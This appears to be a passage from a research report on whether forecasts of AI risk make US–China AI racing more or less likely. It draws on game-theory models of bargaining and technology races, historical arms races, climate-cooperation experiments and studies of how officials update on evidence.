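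Leaders also hide how far they are willing to go. In July 1914 Russia warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and a German minister predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight. In Fearon's model of such bargaining, statements that carry no penalty don't change what the other side demands, because a country would always say whatever got it the best deal. Actions whose penalties would deter a bluffer, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can make war more likely.

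Promises can fail even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon shows this with a model of a declining country and a rising one, simplified here with figures invented for this report. The two countries now have $100 to divide every year for three years, and the winner of a war takes all the money that remains. The declining country has an even chance of winning a war this year and no chance from next year on.

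The declining country can expect $130 if it fights now. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most this year's $100, because from next year the rival will be strong enough to take everything. Both would do better if each got $50 every year, or $150 in total, but nothing can make the rising country keep that promise. The two countries agree on every fact, and a convincing forecast of the shift in power gives the declining one its reason to attack.

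*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious danger. A country that expects superintelligence to make its rival overwhelmingly strong may prefer to attack before the rival finishes building it.

Fearon finds indivisible prizes the least convincing explanation for war, since countries can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but nobody would have accepted that. Being first to superintelligence might also seem indivisible if the winner would control everything from then on.

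Forecasters could help by estimating what second place in the race would be worth. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence, which he takes to include superintelligence, would let a country conquer a nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one that the enemy used. The defender could respond with decoys, hidden submarines or bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. North Korea has 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons already make it quite secure against invasion.

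If Fearon is right that a nuclear power could survive coming second in a race to AGI, governments have less reason to race. He worries more that AGI would help terrorists make biological weapons, a danger that the United States and China would share. A forecast that second place is safe could greatly reduce the pressure to race, but it would be among the hardest to trust. Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's military forecasts were any good, because there are no real cases to test them on.

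### A race between two countries

The next example is also this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Ada and Ben now lead rival countries. They have the same values and attitudes to risk, and they accept the same forecast. Each country can race to build advanced AI or slow down. If only one country races, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country loses 10 if there is a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is p if one country races, 1.2p if both do, and zero if both slow down.

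| Average result for Ada | Ben slows down | Ben races |
|---|---|---|
| Ada slows down | 0 | −1 − 10p |
| Ada races | 1 − 10p | −12p |

If Ben slows down, Ada does better by racing when 1 − 10p is more than zero, or p is below 10%. If Ben races, she does better by racing when −12p is more than −1 − 10p, or p is below 50%. The same thresholds apply to Ben.

| Probability of catastrophe if one country races | What each leader should do |
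|---|---|
| Below 10% | Race, whatever the other does |
| 10% to 50% | Slow down if the other will, and otherwise race |
| Above 50% | Slow down, whatever the other does |

When their shared estimate is below 10%, Ada and Ben are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, but both would do better if neither raced. At 3% they both race, and each loses 0.36 on average. If a new forecast raises their estimate to 8%, the average loss rises to 0.96. This may horrify them both, but they still race, because each would gain 0.2 by racing if the other slowed down.

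If the forecast is 20%, racing alone brings an average loss of 1. Neither leader would then want to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so mutual trust or inspections would be enough to sustain it. At 3% or 8%, inspections alone would not help, because each leader would race even if she knew the other had stopped.

A treaty with penalties could still work below 10%. The penalty for racing would have to exceed 0.7 at 3%, but only 0.2 at 8%. So the increase from 3% to 8% changes nothing by itself, but it would make a treaty easier to enforce.

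Above 10%, a higher forecast also reduces the amount of trust the leaders need. If q is the probability that Ben will slow down, Ada should slow down when

q > (1 − 2p)/(8p)

| Forecast | How likely Ada must think it is that Ben will slow down |
|---|---|
| 12% | 79% |
| 15% | 58% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 40% | 6% |

Some researchers think the real race already resembles the middle range. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, arguing that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation is "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand the risks, which is close to the funders' assumption.

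Fearon thought two states should easily solve a pure trust dilemma by talking, but talking is not enough if neither can see what the other is doing. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets. Miles Brundage doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether a country was using its computers for a forbidden project. A better estimate of p would give both countries a reason to want inspections, but it wouldn't make inspections easier to carry out.

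### Which forecasts would change the race?

The 50% boundary depends on how much the second racer adds to the danger. If both countries racing raised the probability of catastrophe to 1.5p instead of 1.2p, each would slow down at forecasts above 20%, whatever the other did. If it raised the probability to 2p, the boundary would fall to 10% and the middle range would disappear. If the second racer added no danger, Ada would never slow down while Ben was racing, however high the forecast was.

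Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make that last assumption. In their model, the country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A cautious country has a chance x, below 50%, of beating a hasty one. If either country is hasty, both pay a cost c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

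For example, if a careful country has a 20% chance of winning against a hasty rival, and first place is worth 10 more than second, the countries can keep an agreement to be careful only when c, the damage from haste, is above 3. But even if c is 1,000, a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too, because the rival's haste already makes the damage certain. So in this model, evidence that haste would do great damage can make cooperation possible but can't guarantee it.

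Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose each year whether to race, and can punish a rival for racing by racing too. This threat deters cheating better if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that cheats then stands to lose more years of cooperation. Two leaders who agree about the danger may therefore still need a forecast of when AGI will arrive to judge whether they can rely on each other's promises.

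The two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes other facts that forecasters could study. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if the winner paused. The formulas in its appendix give the following thresholds for how many times worse a catastrophe must be than a safe win is good before a state will pause.

| State | Pauses if its rival does | Pauses whatever its rival does |
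|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, and the loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, but the loser gets 30% of the benefits | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, with twice as much uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader, with an 88% chance of winning if both pause | Always | 1.4 |
| The leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier to agree on because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. Evidence that the loser would share in the benefits also helps, even if the estimated risk doesn't change.

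The last two rows show how a dispute can continue when neither side is wrong. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader should pause and its rival should race. They agree about the risk and want the same things, so their choices differ only because one of them is ahead. A forecast could end this dispute by showing that a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, but that judgement depends partly on values.

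### Why both leaders must know that both know

Suppose Ada and Ben each learn of the 20% forecast in a secret briefing. Ada would slow down if she thought Ben was more than 37.5% likely to do the same. But she thinks there is only a 30% chance that he has seen the forecast, and she expects him to race if he hasn't, because he would still believe the risk is 3%. So she races. Ben has seen the forecast and knows that Ada has too, but he also knows that she doubts it has reached him. He expects her to race, so he races too.

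Both leaders now believe the same alarming forecast, and both are in a race that neither wants. The forecast can help them only if it is common knowledge. If a forecaster presented it to them in the same room, each would see the other hear it, and neither could use the other's ignorance as an excuse. Each would also have to know that the other trusted the forecaster. If Ben's ministers publicly dismissed the figure as American propaganda, Ada would have to guess what he privately believed.

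Even common knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will slow down. At 20%, each should still race if she expects the other to, so two leaders with a long history of broken promises might keep racing. Above 50%, they would need neither trust nor common knowledge. A secret briefing to each would be enough, because each would slow down whatever she expected the other to do.

Public forecasts may also prevent fights over dangers that don't exist. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter for peace even when they are false. A government might attack first if it wrongly expected a rival to become able to destroy its entire nuclear arsenal. If both governments thought this was impossible, and each knew the other did too, they would have less reason to fear each other.

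### Who gains from a stated forecast?

Countries don't make decisions the way a single person does. Fearon left out cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while others suffer the losses, although he thought such cases very important in practice.

Suppose we change the example slightly, so that Ada gets a private benefit of 1 from racing, whether or not Ben races, because it helps her win an election. She will then race whatever Ben does if the risk is below 20%, rather than below 10%, and no forecast will make her slow down while Ben is racing. A 15% forecast would make an agreement possible if both leaders served only the national interest, but it wouldn't with Ada's private benefit. She would also have a good reason to say in public that the risk was 5%.

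Laboratories may gain from persuading a government that it is in a race. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that leading laboratories at first promised to benefit all humanity, but over the next two years they and their investors increasingly described a contest that only one side could win. She argues that this language mobilises government support and gives China a reason to join the race. A laboratory that wants subsidies or lighter regulation benefits if officials believe that China is close behind, whether or not it is. Werner herself thought in 2024 that American and Chinese laboratories were nearing parity, so she is objecting to the idea that the winner takes everything, not to the claim that China is close.

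Politicians have their own reasons to talk about winning. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to speed up America's "military AI dominance", according to Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out that a governing party facing election every four years may prefer policies that work against the country's long-term interests. But voters don't always reward racing. The paper cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, so its poll deserves some caution.

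The dispute over chip exports shows how hard it can be to separate forecasts from interests. The American government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Abraham and colleagues note that successive administrations have used such policies both to promote American industry and to deny technology to rivals. Amodei wants to stop these sales to China.

Much of the argument for a ban depends on a forecast of whether it would keep Chinese laboratories behind for years or push Chinese firms to make good chips of their own sooner. Any company that sells chips to China has a reason to predict the second outcome, because it would lose customers under a ban. Anthropic has a reason to predict the first, because a ban would hurt its Chinese competitors. These motives don't make either prediction wrong, and Amodei may well hold his view for the security reasons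 he gives. But listeners learn little from such predictions if the speakers would have made them anyway, as with Russia's warnings in 1914.

Forecasters who sell neither chips nor AI models could ask narrower questions, such as how many advanced chips Chinese factories will produce in 2028 with and without a complete ban. If they predicted that a ban would delay China by two years, a chip company would still lose the sales and would probably still oppose it. Even if neither company changed its position, the forecast could settle the question for members of Congress who have no stake in the sales and don't know which company to believe.

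Statements against the speaker's interest are more informative. A chip company that asked for limits on its own exports would be more convincing than Anthropic, and a laboratory that accepted inspections would be more convincing than one that only promised to be careful. Observers still need to check who else would be hurt, because a laboratory that calls for strict rules might be giving up profits, or it might expect the rules to hurt smaller competitors more.

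### Is it a race at all?

Some critics think that leaders who feel trapped have misunderstood their situation. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that people in AI are going fast and say they are racing, but argues that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". She compares them to cities that each struggle to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. She had already argued in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win this one.

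In the example's terms, Grace doubts that 1 − 10p is above zero. If p is above 10%, a country loses by racing alone, and a leader who thinks she would gain is wrong. The apparent strategic conflict would then be partly a factual disagreement, which a forecast could help settle. But if p is 3%, leaders who see a race are right, so Grace's criticism is only as strong as the evidence that the risk is high.

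An article in Lawfare objects to the metaphor for another reason, which applies even if the risk of catastrophe is low. A race suggests a finish line, but the article treats American superiority in AI as a benefit at the margin, which the government should weigh against its drawbacks as it would with any other technology. If there is no finish line, falling a few months behind is a loss of less than 1. In the example, halving both the gain from racing alone and the loss to the rival would lower the two boundaries from 10% and 50% to 5% and 25%. An 8% forecast, which changed nothing before, would then be enough to make an agreement possible.

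Correcting one leader's mistake may not stop her from racing. If Ada comes to agree with Grace that the risk is 20%, she should still race if she is fairly sure Ben hasn't been persuaded. The wooden horse is a misleading comparison here, because a city that leaves its own horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, while an AI catastrophe in Ben's country would reach Ada's too.

Ada therefore has a strong reason to show Ben her best evidence of danger, including evidence she would normally keep secret. But Ben knows that, whatever the true risk, she would gain if he slowed down. So he has as much reason to doubt her warnings as the Germans had to doubt Russia's, unless he can check the evidence himself or get it from someone who gains nothing when he slows down.

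## Can an accurate forecast make a dispute worse?

Even if Ben checks Ada's evidence of danger and finds it correct, the two leaders could end up worse off than if neither had seen it. That can't happen to a rational person whose results depend only on her own choices.

Suppose Ada is acting alone. Her threshold is 5%, so she loses 19 in a catastrophe and gains 1 from success. If she puts the risk at 4%, pushing on is worth 0.20 on average. A free forecast is about to give her a better estimate, which she thinks has a two-thirds chance of being 1% and a one-third chance of being 10%. At 1% she will push on, which is worth 0.80, and at 10% she will slow down, which is worth nothing. The forecast therefore raises her expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.53. Even a useless forecast would not harm her, because she could ignore it.

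With two leaders, this guarantee disappears. Ada can ignore a forecast, but she can't make Ben ignore it.

### Whose house will burn?

Two neighbours each have a $300,000 house and $100,000 in the bank. One of the houses will burn down this year, and neither owner knows which. They agree to share the loss, so each is certain to end the year with $250,000.

Now suppose that before they sign, a forecaster correctly announces that the house on the left will burn. The owner on the right no longer has a reason to sign. He ends the year with $400,000 and his neighbour with $100,000. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, an even chance of those two results is only as good as having $200,000 for certain. Before the announcement, each would have paid up to $50,000 to keep the forecaster quiet.

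Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) uses claims to corn instead of houses. People in the model can trade claims that pay out only if the harvest is good, or only if it is bad. Someone who secretly knows which harvest is coming can profit by selling the claims that will turn out worthless. If everyone learns which harvest is coming before trading starts, some people gain and others lose, but the amount of corn stays the same. People who dislike risk would pay an outsider not to reveal the harvest before they trade.

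The harm depends on when the news comes and what people can do with it. If the neighbours have already signed a binding contract, the announcement can't undo it. If $10,000 of rewiring would prevent the fire, they should welcome the news, because one would have $390,000 and the other $400,000. Hirshleifer likewise found that public information is valuable when people can still change what they produce. *The Two Faces of Information*, an economics working paper, combines the two effects in one model and shows that even free and precise public information can do more harm than good.

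People may demand a harmful forecast because each expects it to favour them. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. Several owners, each sure of winning, may still pay for it together. Similarly, two governments might both seek a harmful forecast if each expects it to show that it leads in AI.

### Fair rules and known winners

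A treaty can work like the neighbours' contract. People who don't know whether a rule will help or hurt them have a selfish reason to make it fair. Political economists call this ignorance a veil of uncertainty, and a forecast that shows who will win removes it.

In an invented example, the country that builds advanced AI first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. A race also has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A proposed treaty would remove that danger and require the winner to give 40 to the loser. If Ada and Ben have equal chances of winning, racing is worth 40 to each of them and the treaty is worth 50, so both sign.

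A trusted forecast then gives Ada a 90% chance of winning. Racing is now worth 72 to her and the treaty only 58, so she refuses to sign. She would have signed if her chance of winning had been 67% or lower. Ben now wants the treaty even more, because racing is worth only 8 to him.

The forecast removes the selfish reason for equal terms, but Ada and Ben could still agree on unequal ones. A treaty that guaranteed 82 to Ada and 18 to Ben would be better for both than racing, although Ben might have trouble defending it at home. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology races, describes another unequal bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

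Companies could face the same problem if they promised to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates the value of such a promise by averaging over all the capabilities the companies might have, which gives each the same chance of winning. A company that knew it was far ahead would expect to pay out more often than it received.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a front-runner who is confident of winning may race, but one who is less sure can be more willing than its rival to pause. A pause preserves the leader's advantage, while a treaty that shares the prize gives some of that advantage away.

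### Knowing who is ahead

Information about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

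Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how hostile the teams are. A disaster is worth zero to everyone, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

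| Importance of skill and hostility | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. If a team that knows nothing reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous for no reason. The gain and the loss balance when

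s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but if it is strong, it expects to win and so it can be careful. The winner is therefore likely to be dangerous only when all the teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ rises.

When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.5. The rival would rather accept a 50% chance of disaster than lose, so the leader has to be less careful too. The leader's win is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the rival couldn't overtake it even by taking no precautions. This creates a 70% chance of disaster, even though both teams are rational and neither is mistaken about the other. With a gap of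 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe and still win.

The last row of the table is an exception to the pattern. When the teams are less hostile and skill matters little, full knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins, that the teams can't make agreements, and that everyone already knows how much danger each level of safety brings. The extra information is only about which teams are strong, so the results are no reason to hide a forecast of the danger itself.

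Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, luck matters too. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not hostility. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

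In an example with very hostile states, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when m is above 6, it is more dangerous for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. Below 6, public knowledge is safer. When m is low, a small lead decides little, so neither state gains much by cutting corners, even in a close race. States that discover they are far apart also compete less. But it is still at least as safe for neither state to know any capabilities as for each to know only its own.

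In the basic version of both models, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause a disaster as well, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the burden of its own caution while both benefit from it.

Knowledge of AI companies' capabilities today is somewhere between private and public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a delay before rivals can observe a company's internal systems. An accurate forecast of what those systems could do would shorten the delay. Whether that made the race safer would depend partly on m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to measure.

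It would also depend on whether the companies had agreed to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for hostile teams. The results may differ because neither firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can check whether the other is keeping to the slower pace.

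People may also care more about their position than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the competition. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to develop AI less safely. Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect this of a state that could still catch up, but they expect a state that knows it is hopelessly behind to stop racing.

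### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a trusted forecaster is about to say when AI will be able to do all valuable work. If she says 2035, both countries will continue at their present speed and that AI will arrive in 2035. If she says 2029, both will panic and double their spending, and it will arrive in 2029. Either forecast would prove accurate, so nobody could use her record for accuracy to judge which one she should have published. Conversely, a warning can look like a mistake because it frightened people into preventing the disaster.

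Emery-Xu and colleagues describe several historical cases that come close to this. They chose the cases to illustrate their model, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does.

In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by claiming that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The mistaken forecast had helped to cause an arms race. An accurate forecast in 1957 might have prevented some of the build-up, but the correction in 1961 didn't end it, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

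The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of accurate information speeding up a race. The Americans knew about the Soviet satellite programme but had underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch he made the delayed American programme urgent, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later. Sputnik was a demonstration rather than a forecast, but a convincing forecast of the launch might have had a similar effect.

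The atomic bomb is the closest match to the worry about short AI timelines. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take to build. It greatly increased spending on the bomb, which reached 0.4% of national income by 1944, and put less emphasis on safety. But the country had also entered the war in December 1941, so the forecast doesn't fully explain the hurry.

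Mistaken beliefs about rivals also mattered. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. An accurate forecast of German progress might therefore have slowed the race, even though an accurate forecast of American progress encouraged it.

The evidence is weaker for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Critics of regulation already cite the danger of losing ground, but they could do so without having been persuaded by a forecast. To show that forecasts of short timelines cause racing, historians would need evidence such as a budget or launch date that a government changed because of a particular forecast.

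*AI race*, an article on an effective altruism wiki, describes a drawback of withholding information to avoid this. If AI developers learn from Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safer, they may become more secretive, and secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build trust.

### Knowing where the danger lies

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest instead that accurate information can help people cooperate. In a study by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, cooperation collapsed when participants were uncertain about a shared danger and partly recovered when they had precise knowledge of it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe that study and report their own in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

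Barrett and Dannenberg put people into groups of ten and gave each person €31, of which they could spend €11. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, which stood for cheap and expensive ways to cut emissions. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players could make nonbinding proposals and pledges.

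Ten groups played under each of five conditions, which differed only in how precisely the players knew the number of chips their group needed. The middle column of the table, calculated from the rules, shows roughly how much a player gains by buying one more chip when the group's total is already within the uncertain range.

| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
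|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player should stop buying them in the last three conditions, whatever the others do. The group would still gain from each chip, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the range is only ten chips wide, each additional chip reduces the chance of the loss enough that even a selfish player should buy it. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not change the success rate, but narrowing it from 20 to ten did.

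Real governments would probably get such information partway through, after years of uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 40 groups of six people. Each person had $40 and ten rounds in which to contribute toward a group target. A group that missed its target lost 90% of the money its members had kept.

Of the groups that knew from the start that they needed $120, 90% raised it. Of those that knew only that the target was between $0 and $240, 30% raised $120. Halfway through the game, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. When it narrowed to $84–156, 40% raised $120, and when it narrowed to $108–132, 70% did. With only ten groups in each condition, even the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance (p = 0.179), although the narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half.

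Even with the narrower warning, only 20% of the groups raised the $22 per player that would have made them completely safe. Most aimed for the middle of the range, which left about an even chance of disaster.

The players' situation was simpler than that of AI leaders. They all faced the same loss, and no player could win a prize by being the last to contribute. Forecasters are also far from being able to say, as precisely as these groups needed, how capable AI must become before people lose control of it. A forecast that narrowed the possibilities from ten generations of AI models to five would be a great scientific achievement, but it might not change governments' behaviour any more than the wider warning changed the players'.

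### Shared danger and relative position

Uncertainty about who could beat whom protected the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but the players in the climate experiments were hurt by uncertainty about a danger that threatened them all. Forecasts about a shared danger are therefore more likely to help rivals cooperate, and forecasts about their relative position are more likely to make them compete.

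There are exceptions in both directions. A forecast of the danger can divide leaders who had agreed, as it did when Ada and Ben learned that the risk was 10% rather than 2%. A reassuring forecast can remove leaders' only reason to slow down. But news about relative position can calm a race if it shows that a feared rival is far behind, as it might have done for the Americans in 1957.

Many questions about AI concern both its dangers and which country is ahead. Governments can use a forecast of when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers to judge how long they have to prepare, but also how quickly they must move to win. A forecaster could reduce this pressure to race by asking how many years of safety research such a system would need, without saying which country was closest to building it. Some pressure would remain, because each government would compare the answer with what it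 knew about its own laboratories.

Ada and Ben may do best to negotiate a treaty while neither knows who is ahead, just as agreeing early would have saved the two neighbours. They could use forecasts of the shared danger to negotiate it, and include inspections in the terms. Once the treaty binds them, each will need accurate information about the other's progress to check that the other is complying. But if the inspections show that one of them is far ahead, that one may regret having signed, so the penalties for leaving must be high enough to prevent it.

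## Do officials change course when they are given better evidence?

Ada and Ben act on a forecast as soon as they trust it. Real officials also have to consider budgets, colleagues and voters, and they may misread the evidence or never get round to using it. Experiments suggest that some officials change course when the evidence supports a cheap measure that serves a goal they already have. There is much less evidence about disputes like those over AI.

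### Mayors and tax letters

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test, two experiments run in Brazil with a national association of municipalities. Brazilian mayors have wide powers over local schools, health and taxes.

In the first, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own towns. The researchers then offered them the result of a randomised study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. Each official held lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36.

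Officials who saw a study's result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, and gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter didn't change their estimates. Good and bad news had similar effects on average, and officials were no more willing to accept results that fitted their earlier views.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite 937 others. The speaker explained that such letters had raised tax payments by about 12%, showed a sample letter and handed out a short summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

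The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of those in the uninvited group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, though the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 21 points. Because most of the invited mayors did not attend, being invited raised the figure by only about four points.

The research findings may not be what persuaded the mayors. Letters cost so little that even a mayor who expected them to bring in only 5% more already had good reason to send them. Some mayors may just have needed reminding that the letters existed, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a bare recommendation might have worked as well. But the session did leave people better informed. More than a year later, mayors and tax officials in the municipalities that had attended gave estimates about 20% closer to the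 12% figure than the others did.

### How officials misread evidence

An official who believes a study may still misinterpret it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people, mostly at development-bank offices and workshops. About a fifth were policymakers, defined as mid-level government staff who run programmes or advise on them. The rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

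Participants first gave probabilities for the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, with wide, narrow or no margins of error, and gave their probabilities again. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that someone with these habits who read six typical studies would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while a perfect reasoner would expect 4.1. That person's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2.

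The policymakers started out expecting larger effects than the researchers did. They were also more certain, although they knew less about the programmes.

Those errors are modest, and the evidence still influenced decisions about real money. The researchers asked 308 participants to divide funds between cash transfers to poor families, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw larger estimated benefits from cash transfers allocated 7 percentage points more of the money to the transfers. Those who saw wide margins of error allocated 8 percentage points less to the transfers and shifted most of that money to further research.

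Ignoring uncertainty could matter more for AI, where forecasts have very wide margins of error. If a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 10% but could defend anything from 1% to 40%, an official may remember only the 10%. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a margin of error. A forecaster might tell officials how many comparable forecasts she has made and how often she was right.

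Unlike the previous two experiments, a Danish study dealt with a subject that divides political parties, namely whether private companies or the public sector should provide public services. In 2014, the researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 took part. Each councillor saw a table of invented figures on, for example, how many parents were satisfied with two schools. Councillors had to do a little arithmetic to see that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

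When the suppliers were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors picked the better one. When one was public and the other private, the councillors' political views affected their choices. Between 84% and 98% of those whose views the figures supported most strongly chose correctly, compared with between 38% and 61% of those whose views the figures went most against.

More evidence didn't reduce the disagreement. In a further test, the team gave councillors one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. When the private supplier was better, the gap between its keenest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mainly because supporters got better at identifying the right answer. The pattern was weaker when the public supplier was better, so it is less certain that the gap grows with more evidence than that it exists.

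In another experiment, with 889 councillors, having to justify their answers made the politicians rely more on their existing views, while the same requirement made members of the public rely less on theirs. A politician may be more practised at defending a position, and has more to lose by abandoning it. The result is a reason to doubt that public debate over a forecast will force leaders to take it seriously.

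Still, the figures were fictitious and the answers had no consequences. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the Danish team, expect evidence to affect political attitudes eventually. They point out that few Danish politicians could deny something unambiguous for years and stay credible. But a forecast is never unambiguous before the event, and leaders may not have years to decide about AI.

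### Evidence that cities had paid for

Officials can also ignore evidence that they understand and have no political reason to dislike. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their messages to residents. The cities had tested the changes on their own residents, so nobody could object that the evidence came from elsewhere. The cities later adopted 27% of the changes.

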